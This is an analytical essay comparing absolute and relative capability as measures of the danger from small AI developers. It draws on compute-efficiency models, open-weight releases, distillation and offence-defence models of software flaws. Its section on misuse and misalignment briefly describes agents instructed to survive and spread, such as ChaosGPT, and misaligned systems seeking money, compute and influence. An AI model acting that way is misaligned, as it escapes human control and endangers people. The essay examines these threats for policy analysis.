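# Absolute and relative capability as measures of danger from small AI developers

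## What the two measures say and where they disagree

The cost of building an AI system of a given ability falls each year, because chips get cheaper and researchers find training methods that need fewer arithmetic operations. Abilities that once took a leading laboratory's budget therefore come within reach of small developers, meaning firms, groups or individuals with far less money, who may train their own model or adapt someone else's. Some of those abilities could be dangerous, such as skill at breaking into computers or designing pathogens, and the worry is that a great many people will end up with them. A common reply is that the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, released or not, keeps advancing. The companies at the frontier also gain from cheaper training, so by the time a small firm can match today's best model, they will have something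 better.

This description is probably right. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz work through a simple case in which a large company is the first to reach some dangerous ability X. Efficiency gains later bring X within a small company's budget, but by then the same gains have let the large company reach a more dangerous ability, Y. This alone doesn't show that the small company is safe, because X may still allow whatever it allowed when the large company first reached it. The large company's possession of Y matters for safety only if somebody can use Y to stop X.

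The reply is about rank, so it addresses the worry about harm only if we add a claim about what danger depends on. People who use an absolute measure judge danger by what a system can do, regardless of what other systems can do. People who use a relative measure judge it by how far a system trails the systems that defenders have.

The two measures can disagree widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a small developer's best system scores 40 on some scale of ability, the defenders' best scores 60, and both gain ten points a year. Suppose also that a system needs to score 65 to cause a catastrophe against today's defences. By the absolute measure the danger arrives in the third year, but by the relative measure it never arrives, because the defenders stay twenty points ahead. The measures can also disagree in the other direction. A small developer that catches up with the defenders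 at 50 is alarming by the relative measure, even though no system at 50 can do much.

### The argument from absolute capability

1. Some ability is enough, in the hands of a person willing to use it, to do very great harm.
2. The cost of getting that ability falls over time.
3. So ever more actors can do that harm.

The best-known case for the first premise comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, it needs only an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without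 telling them why. A ban on nuclear physics fails because the secret leaks or scientists abroad make the same discovery. After explosions over a few cities, governments might find the will to confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs, and many more cities would be destroyed. The governments would presumably have had the best bombs throughout, but this would not have protected those cities.

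Bostrom generalizes the story into a hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point produce a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no world authority can solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

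The step from "someone can cause a catastrophe" to "someone will" relies on the variety of people's motives. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy on a huge scale whatever the consequences for themselves. If the share were exactly one in a million, a hundred people able to use some ability would have about a one in ten thousand chance of including such a person, while a hundred million would include about a hundred. The number needed to cause a catastrophe depends on how much harm each can do. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five who need a year to build one small, bulky bomb, and thinks it possible that the great majority of cities would survive in such a world. If the same team instead had a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one successful team anywhere would be enough to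 cause a catastrophe.

He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He leaves the second premise largely to others, since he is asking what would happen if destruction were easy. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) half-jokingly calls the growing ease of destruction "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops one point every eighteen months. The economist Robin Hanson was unpersuaded. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series in which small groups do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. The premise has better support for AI, because researchers have measured the fall in training costs, but those measurements don't track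 damage, as the series Hanson asked for would.

### The argument from relative capability

1. To do great harm, an attacker needs a target that nobody has adequately defended.
2. Defenders hold stronger systems than small developers do.
3. With a stronger system, defenders can find and close the openings that a weaker one would exploit.
4. So a trailing system achieves little, and danger depends on the gap.

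In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe how companies with leading models could offer tools that detect and respond to cyberattacks by weaker models, or that spot automated disinformation. Even where models have stopped improving, a rich defender can run more copies of them, or run them faster.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has made the fullest public case for this view. In 2024, as TIME reported, he argued that if everyone had similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power could check bad actors with less. He made the case again in August 2026 in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which compares AI defenders to police and armies, who are better armed than the citizens they protect. He wrote that if only one person had superhuman hacking ability, that person could break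 into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to harden every system.

In Zuckerberg's version, defenders get their advantage by running the same models on more hardware, and they have more advanced models only "in some cases". He can therefore favour publishing strong models and still expect the defence to win. But this is a weaker advantage than having a better model. A thousand copies of a model can check a thousand programs for flaws, but it is less clear what they add when defenders need a vaccine that has to go through trials. On biology, Zuckerberg makes a different argument. He observes that people have been able to synthesize harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done serious harm with them, and he recommends controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments. Only the point about treatments has much to do with defenders having more AI.

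Writers on each side concede a good deal. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes once some technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent the damage. Heim and Pilz suggest that AI might be used to build defences, but add that in fields such as biotechnology even superior models may not be enough. The two sides still disagree about the first premise of each list, which concerns whether an ability is sufficient for great harm by itself or only where defences are inadequate. The answer may differ from one kind of harm to another.

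### Three ways for a small developer to get an ability

The most direct way for a small developer to gain a capability is to train a model. Hardware prices and estimates of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a given level of performance requires, show roughly how long a developer with a small budget will trail one with a large budget. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, which lengthens the delay. The delay may be short for narrow scientific models. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, a language model of the same period.

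Small developers can avoid the cost of training by downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and nobody can recall after release. This route depends on which models companies choose to publish and when, and trends in cost have little bearing on it. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta said in August 2026 that it was opening the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer, and that a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 would follow within weeks. A small developer who takes this route trails the frontier by the gap between the best published model and the best unpublished one. Even if small firms are estimated to need two more years to train a model with some ability, they could have that ability next month if a company publishes such a model. Theft of a model's parameters has much the same effect, though Pilz and colleagues expect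 it mainly from sophisticated actors such as states, competitors and major terrorist groups.

The remaining way is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger, stronger one. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta made its Glimmer models this way, with its own proprietary Muse Spark as the teacher. An outsider can attempt the same with a model that another company sells access to, and Zuckerberg defends the practice on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". This route is the hardest to measure from outside, because one would need to know how much of the teacher's ability the smaller model retains and how often the teacher's owner notices the copying. Unlike the download route, it is closed to outsiders if the owner doesn't let them query the model.

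### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats terrorism and loss of control as separate threats, but describes one case that involves both, in which a person releases a capable agent without safeguards and tells it to survive and spread. The paper argues that one such person would be enough, though it acknowledges that early attempts came to nothing, including ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm.

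On the absolute view, misalignment increases the danger from small developers. Hurried, careless or mistaken developers can produce a misaligned system without the rare motive that mass murder requires, and they are surely more common than one in a million. Good conduct by the leading laboratories would not remove the problem. Bostrom remarks of accidental catastrophes that a cautious first actor helps only if many incautious ones do not soon follow with the same technology.

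The relative view may also be stronger for misaligned systems than for misuse. A terrorist needs to release a pathogen only once, whereas a misaligned system that wants lasting power would have to get money, computers and influence that stronger systems already guard. Zuckerberg too expects safety to come from many agents and several laboratories' models keeping one another in check. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that such a hope requires a majority of friendly AIs to be able to protect people from a few unfriendly ones, and the first powerful AI to be unable to do catastrophic harm alone. He argued that the technology determines whether a single defector can do such harm, and that no human decision will change this. Zuckerberg's essay contains a version of the same difficulty. He writes that a system that improves itself might get a hundred times more intelligence from the same electricity. One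 running on a fraction of the world's hardware could then outweigh everyone else combined, so a developer with such a system would not trail for long.

### What would decide between them

Which measure suits a particular danger depends on four facts. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend, or be able to do, to cancel a given effort by an attacker. A defender's lead in capability protects people if a modest lead is enough to cancel the attack, but its size doesn't matter if no realistic lead would be enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage both in biology and against critical infrastructure, while Meta's chief executive is more hopeful about defence. Yudkowsky thought attackers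 generally have the advantage, and noted that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests. That history is selective, and a review of military cases by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which Pilz and colleagues cite, found that the balance varied a great deal from one technology to another.

Defence also takes time, so a lot depends on how long defenders have an ability before attackers get it without safeguards. To lengthen this head start, Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that engineers can repair critical systems before release. He writes in the same essay that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. He is referring to competing laboratories, but if one of them publishes its weights, small developers catch up the same day. The interval between Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview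 and GLM-5.3 is a recent test of how long a head start lasts.

A third factor is how many targets the defence covers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe infrastructure software that goes unpatched for years or decades because the operator cannot interrupt the service or the supplier has gone out of business. A browser such as Chrome is far better protected because it is updated frequently. If a defender's model finds a flaw in the software that water plants use, each plant is no safer until somebody installs the fix there, and an attacker needs only one unpatched plant.

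The last disagreement is over how far to trust the stronger systems and the people who run them. Under the relative measure, a lead at the frontier counts as protection, but it protects others only while the leaders use it for that purpose. When Zuckerberg made his case in 2024, Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, answered in TIME that not all large actors are benevolent and that authoritarian states would turn such models to their own ends. The strongest systems might also be misaligned. Zuckerberg shares part of this concern. He says the most dangerous scenario for losing control of AI is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Yet that scenario would also leave small developers furthest behind.

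## How one efficiency gain reaches a large lab, a mid-sized firm and an individual

The case of ability X and the more dangerous ability Y comes from a formal model that Pilz, Heim and Brown released in 2023 and published in 2025 at AAAI, a large AI conference. They adapted it from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), in which Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when AI systems need less data to learn the same thing. The 2023 model replaces data with spending on computation. One can use it to estimate how long after a leading laboratory a firm or an individual gets X, and what happens to the leader's advantage in the meantime.

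### From money to performance

A developer spends i dollars and gets b arithmetic operations for them. How many depends on the price performance of hardware, f_h:

b = f_h(i)

The developer uses those operations to train a model, whose performance p depends on algorithmic efficiency, f_a:

p = f_a(b)

Substituting f_h into f_a gives performance as a function of spending, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so any fixed budget buys more performance each year, which is called the performance effect.

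The access effect is a fall in the price of X. Suppose X needs a certain level of performance, and a budget of i* is just enough to reach it this year. Next year i* will buy more than enough. As long as spending slightly less gives a slightly weaker model, some smaller budget will then be just enough. On a graph of performance against spending, both effects are the same shift of one curve. The curve moves up, so each budget buys more performance, and this also moves it left, so each level of performance costs less.

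Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean something that developers measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. Capabilities are what the model can do in the world, such as writing working software. Performance improves continuously, but a capability may appear suddenly, so they treat X as a threshold on the performance scale.

Large compute investors, who spend heavily to advance the frontier, cross the threshold first. "Secondary actors" cross it next. They include large companies that build AI into their products without trying to lead and small companies that develop models on a limited budget. Individuals, academic researchers and small collaborative projects cross last, when the other two groups are already well above the threshold. The order can't change, because everyone in the model is on the same curve and whoever spends more is further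 up it. The leaders' continued advantage is therefore close to an assumption. It depends on each actor spending the same amount every year, everyone having the same chips and methods, and nobody using a model that somebody else trained.

### A worked example

Suppose X costs $1 billion to train in year 0, chip prices stay the same, and algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated roughly this rate after putting many models and benchmarks on one scale. The cost of training X then falls to about $167 million after one year, $28 million after two, $4.6 million after three and $0.8 million after four. A firm with $100 million to spend reaches X after 1.3 years, and a group with $1 million after 3.9 years. Each tenfold cut in the budget adds about 1.3 years to the wait.

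This is only an illustration. Nobody knows what a given dangerous ability would cost to train, and the billion is a round number.

When the group with $1 million reaches X, a leader still spending $1 billion has a thousand times as much effective compute, meaning the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of current algorithms. The leader had the same advantage in year 0. Both sides gain sixfold a year, so the ratio of their effective compute stays equal to the ratio of their budgets. If we judge danger by that ratio, the group is no more dangerous after 3.9 years, although it has become dangerous by the absolute measure.

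The dates are sensitive to the rate of progress, and estimates of the rate differ a lot:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | $100 million reaches X after | $1 million reaches X after |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 16× | 0.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others that covers 2012 to 2023. Two older price declines that Pilz and colleagues quote are in the same range. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. Two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3 for at least $4.6 million, the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year. Both declines include the effect of cheaper hardware.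 Pilz, Heim and Brown cite an estimate that the price performance of AI chips doubles about every two years, and combining this with the sixfold rate would cut the group's 3.9 years to 3.2.

The two fastest rates are the ends of a range in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The essay looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the result depends on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for poor algorithms with a lot of compute.

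The essay's quantity is arguably the right one for judging how dangerous abilities spread. If the first developer to reach X trained wastefully, others can soon follow for far less money. But they can remove that waste only once, so it would be a mistake to compound a sixtyfold gain over several years. An efficiency gain of three to six times a year seems the safer assumption over a long period, with a faster rate for the first year.

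### Growing budgets and secret methods

In practice, leaders' budgets grow. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and that training costs went from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If the leader in the example doubled its spending every two years, it would be spending $3.8 billion by the time the group with $1 million reached X, and would have 3,800 times the group's effective compute. The group would still reach X on the same day, so growing budgets at the top are reassuring only to someone who already accepts the relative measure.

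Secrecy is different because it also delays the small developer. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now reach outsiders mostly through leaks, employees who change jobs, or independent discovery. If outsiders learn each method two years late, the group gets X after 5.9 years. Some leading companies also design their own chips, so they probably pay less per operation than their customers do.

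The assumption that people use only models they have trained is the least realistic of the three. A small developer can download an open-weight model instead, and the calculation then does not apply.

### Performance ceilings and the meek models argument

The leader's advantage shrinks if a model already does a task about as well as anyone needs, because more compute then adds little while smaller developers keep catching up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. A ceiling can be technical, when the model has extracted everything its data contain, or practical, when further gains no longer matter to users. For example, teaching a model rare words does not improve a voice-controlled appliance that only has to recognize a fixed set of commands.

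A harmful task could also have a practical ceiling. If a moderately capable model can already do everything some attack requires, a better model gives the attacker no further advantage, and soon every developer can build a model good enough for the attack. The defender's task may have no such ceiling, or a lower one, and we can't determine which from the paper's model.

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT apply this reasoning to language models in general in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025). They argue that returns to compute diminish so strongly that cheap models will end up close to the best ones, even if the richest companies increase their compute exponentially faster than everyone else. Their argument is based on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as training compute rises, but flattens towards a floor that no model can go below.

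Suppose a model's distance from the floor is inversely proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.15, a made-up figure. A leader with a thousand times the follower's effective compute is then 2.8 times closer to the floor. If effective compute grows sixfold a year for both, both distances shrink by about a quarter each year. A leader at 0.10 above the floor and a follower at 0.28 are 0.18 apart today and less than 0.05 apart after five years. Spending more would not preserve the leader's advantage, because the leader cannot go below the floor. Its lead can therefore never be larger than the follower's own distance from the floor, which keeps shrinking as long as the follower's effective compute grows.

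The arithmetic is sound, but it is about loss, and we care about what models can do. Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that models can differ in capability in ways their loss does not reflect. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the values from Kaplan's charts. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 12 points worse.

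Small differences in loss can also go with large differences in ability. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4 on the index. Its loss was only 0.042 lower than that of the three Sonnet models, but its score was about 40 to 50 points higher. Reinforcement learning accounts for some of that difference, though nobody has shown how much. A follower could come within a few hundredths of the leader's loss and still have a much less capable model.

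The meek models argument makes it likely that followers will catch up on the quantity it concerns, but the gap in capability remains uncertain. Convergence in capability would be bad on both the absolute and the relative measure of danger, because small developers would have the dangerous ability and defenders would have lost most of the lead that was supposed to protect against it. A partial consolation is that a narrow lead is sometimes enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, in which a slightly faster program can take most of the profit.

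### Advances that help only large models

Both the worked example and the meek models argument assume that a new method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested this by sorting methods into two groups. A "compute-independent" method gives a similar improvement at every scale. A "compute-dependent" method improves the model when the developer has more compute, but at a small scale it helps little or even makes the model worse. They measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level.

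Two of the most important advances of the past decade are compute-dependent. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has an estimated efficiency gain of 20 to 50 times, but older networks called LSTMs are more efficient at small scales. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few parts of a large network to process each word, have a gain of about seven times and do best in very large models. Other methods, such as a better way of encoding the positions of words, help developers of any size. When Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models at two sizes, the compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and made little difference to the larger ones. These results fit the theory, but the experiments did not reach the scale at which the large benefits should appear.

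According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that draws on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.), the transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing as developers scale up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how this kind of gain widens the gap between large and small developers. In his example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times more efficient in the small developer's run of 10^20 operations and four times more efficient in the large developer's run of 10^25. The large developer starts with 100,000 times as much compute, and after both adopt the design it has the equivalent of about 360,000 times as much.

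The access effect also weakens. As the price of X falls, the training run that produces X gets smaller, so each further cut has to come from methods that work at a smaller scale. In the worked example, the price might fall from $1 billion to $100 million as fast as the sixfold rate implies, but take longer to fall from $10 million to $1 million.

How much this protects anyone depends on which developers count as small. The transformer's estimated gain comes from experiments in 2017, in which the smaller of two transformers took only 3.3 × 10^18 operations to train. Meta used 30.84 million hours of Nvidia H100 time to train Llama 3.1-405B, and put the total at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At that rate, $1 million buys about 6 × 10^23 operations if a chip rents for $2 an hour. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts designs bring the most benefit above roughly 10^23 operations,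 which a developer with $1 million can reach but an individual with $10,000 cannot. The methods that would keep the million-dollar developer behind are those that work only in today's largest training runs, and their developers have published little about them.

### Algorithms as the main source of recent gains

Kaplan's article is also relevant to what a small budget can achieve. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records. He credits rapid algorithmic progress, which according to 机器之心 he thinks has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities over the past few years. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run.

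This looks alarming for anyone who hoped that the size of training runs would keep small developers out. In *backslashN's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it bad news for plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since a cluster too small for anyone to watch might soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that Anthropic had spoken only of "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

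By the rough conversion above, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $160 million, which is within reach of a well-funded company but far beyond an individual's means. If efficiency improved sixfold a year for everybody, the cost would fall to $1 million in a little under three years. But developers may not all share equally in the gains. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. If he is right, even another leading laboratory would get a weaker model from the same number of operations, and a small developer with only published methods would probably do worse.

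Small developers are also badly placed to find such methods themselves. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments and for generating training data as well as for the final training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. By that formula, a developer with as many researchers as a leading laboratory but a thousandth of its research compute would progress about 22 times more slowly, and a developer with fewer researchers would be slower still.

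If algorithms are now the main source of progress, a small developer's budget matters less than it did, and its access to other people's methods matters more. A laboratory can keep a method secret for years, until one departing employee or one detailed paper makes it available to everyone at once. The smooth fall in the worked example would then be a series of sudden drops, and an estimate based on the average rate could be wrong by years in either direction. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. This would probably widen the gap with small developers in the short run, because the laboratories whose AI is best at this research would benefit first.

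### What the model leaves open

The model's equations compare developers with one another and don't represent targets, attacks or defences. In the worked example, the leader has a thousand times as much effective compute as the group that has just reached X. With the made-up exponent used earlier, this puts the leader's AI 2.8 times closer to the lowest possible loss. Whether an AI that predicts text that much better can stop what a weaker one does with X depends on facts about viruses, software or power stations.

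Pilz and colleagues say that a lead protects people only under certain conditions. Large companies may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them. A tool that guards other people's networks needs permission to enter them, and perhaps to act there without waiting for a human. A tool that looks for manipulation may have to read private messages. The lead is also largest over an individual attacker, and much smaller over an authoritarian state or a well-funded, irresponsible company.

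A leader may also choose to give up some of its lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that the gap could narrow if frontier developers put safety ahead of new capabilities, and that during a long pause the access effect would keep bringing dangerous models within reach of more people. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At the sixfold rate, the price of X falls by about 19 per cent in six weeks, so the leader would lose only a little of its lead. A two-year pause would cut the price to a thirty-sixth. That probably overstates the fall if the pause also stopped research on new methods, because small developers inherit much of their progress from the leaders.

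In the example, the leader has X for 3.9 years before anyone with $1 million does. The equations do not include whether the leader uses that time to repair the systems that X threatens.

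## What happens when attackers and defenders both improve

While a leading laboratory uses its head start to repair systems, attackers improve too, so a lot depends on how the balance between them shifts as both get stronger. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) analyzes this for several kinds of attack, and its results suggest that the same progress can make people less safe at first and safer later.

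### Why growing investment can favour attack first and defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe write the expected success of an attack as a function F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. Investment can mean money, troops, or capability, such as the number of software flaws someone can find, so better AI counts as more investment. They keep the ratio of D to A fixed, raise both, and check whether the attacker does better or worse.

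The balance between attack and defence can change when both sides increase their spending by the same factor. For example, a wall along half of a long border achieves little because attackers can go around it, so a defender who doubles the budget and completes the wall gets much more than twice the protection. Earlier writers often assumed instead that scale makes no difference, so that if $3 million spent on attack is just enough to beat $1 million spent on defence, $6 million should be just enough to beat $2 million.

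Their model of a ground invasion has the same feature. Suppose the attacker can strike at any of ten points on a front and needs more than twice the defender's troops at a point to break through there. One unit is the most troops that can usefully fight at one point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker masses at a few points. By their formula, if each side has one unit, 0.8 of a unit breaks through. If each has three, 1.2 units break through. If each has five, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't fit more than one unit at any of them.

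For software, they count the flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not, known as zero-days. If a system has N flaws and each unit of effort finds one of them at random, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D) / N

zero-days. In a system with 100 flaws, two sides that each find 10 leave the attacker with 9. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each the number is back to 9, and at 100 it is zero.

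The attacker gains early on because the attacker and defender, searching at random, seldom find the same gaps. Later, the defender has closed nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern when a fully defended point is safe, the defender can eventually cover every point, the attacker can find gaps before then, and an attack that fails at every point fails overall.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition about covering every point. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time, on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100, so the attacker benefits when both sides grow in proportion. A solid wall of interceptors could stop every missile, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Swarms of defensive drones might achieve full coverage, since drones can hover, coordinate and deal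 with several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is far from certain. They left pathogens, which may favour attackers throughout, to later work.

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, made a similar forecast for software by reviewing what AI had done at each step of attack and defence. They expected attackers to benefit more in the short term, but thought a coordinated effort could eventually shift the advantage to defenders.

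### A program with 100 flaws

The formula can be restated in terms of shares. If a program has 100 flaws, and the defender fixes a share d of them while the attacker independently finds a share a, the attacker can use 100(1 − d)a flaws on average. The last column below gives the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw, assuming the flaws are independent of each other.

| Defender fixes | Attacker finds | Usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
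|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 2 | 87% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.9 | 60% |
| 95% | 90% | 4.5 | 99% |
| 0% (fixes never installed) | 40% | 40 | nearly 100% |
| 0% (fixes never installed) | 90% | 90 | nearly 100% |

If both sides improve from the first row to the second, the attacker finds more than twice as many flaws but can use less than half as many. Someone who looked only at the attacker's ability would have expected the number of usable flaws to rise, so the relative measure fits this case better. That measure is no longer reassuring if the defender stays at 95 per cent, because the number of usable flaws then rises to 4.5. To cancel the attacker's improvement, the defender has to cut the share of flaws it misses from 5 per cent to about 2.2 per cent.

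The absolute measure fits machines that never install fixes, because the number of flaws attackers can use against them rises from 40 to 90 however capable the defender's best system is. Machines in organisations that install fixes late are in the same position until the fixes are installed.

Even in the good case, an attacker may need only one flaw, and the chance that it has at least one it can use is still 60 per cent. The defender's lead also shrank from 55 percentage points to 9 while the number of usable flaws fell, so a relative measure that simply subtracted one side's score from the other's would have shown danger increasing. The defender protected the program by missing few flaws, which a large lead alone does not guarantee.

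### When both sides find the same flaws

All these figures assume that the two searches are independent. Suppose instead that some flaws are easy to find and others hard, and that each side finds everything up to its own level of skill. The attacker can then use 100(a − d) flaws if it is ahead of the defender, and none if it is behind. The number of usable flaws falls to zero in every row where users install the fixes. The relative measure is then exactly right, and a defender with a lead of one percentage point is as well protected as one with a lead of fifty. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that partial overlap between the flaws each side finds also favours the defender, and suggested in 2019 that automated tools might produce more overlap than human researchers do.

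Evidence from 2026 suggests that separate groups do find the same bugs. Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer of the Linux kernel, said in remarks quoted by Willison (2026) that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. He said that most were correct, and that every day two people found the same bug, possibly with different tools, which had "never happened before". The kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

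These reports come from people trying to help, but an attacker with similar tools would presumably find many of the same bugs. Fixing those bugs takes them away from attackers too, but users are exposed until they have the fix. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. If both sides find the same flaws, the outcome depends more on whether defenders fix them before attackers use them than on which side finds more.

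The duplicates also come from people with broadly comparable tools. A trailing model probably finds mostly a subset of what a leading one finds, but these reports don't establish that.

### New flaws and limited capacity for repair

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. In practice, developers keep writing code, which adds new flaws to the original 100. The supply never runs out, so the defender has to find and fix flaws faster than new ones appear.

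*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats open vulnerabilities like customers waiting in a queue. In one example, AI raises the arrival rate of vulnerabilities from 5 to 20 per unit of time and makes both attackers and defenders four times faster. The usual number of open vulnerabilities stays the same, although each one stays open for less time. This supports the relative measure, but only if every part of the defence speeds up equally.

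Repair is the part most likely to lag. A team that can fix ten flaws a week can handle five new reports a week, but if AI raises that to twenty, the backlog grows by ten a week. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) adds that overloaded teams get worse at picking out the urgent reports, and concludes that faster discovery alone is not enough for defence. The kernel's maintainers had to bring in more people to handle their reports. A frontier model that only finds flaws would have added to their work, but one that also writes and tests reliable fixes might reduce it.

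### Whether the balance ever changes much

One could object that people have predicted such upheavals before. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, notes that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, and that terrorists now carry more computing power than IBM had then, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by six orders of magnitude without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war per head show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need good security of their own, so a technology that favours attack or defence would change the balance of power less.

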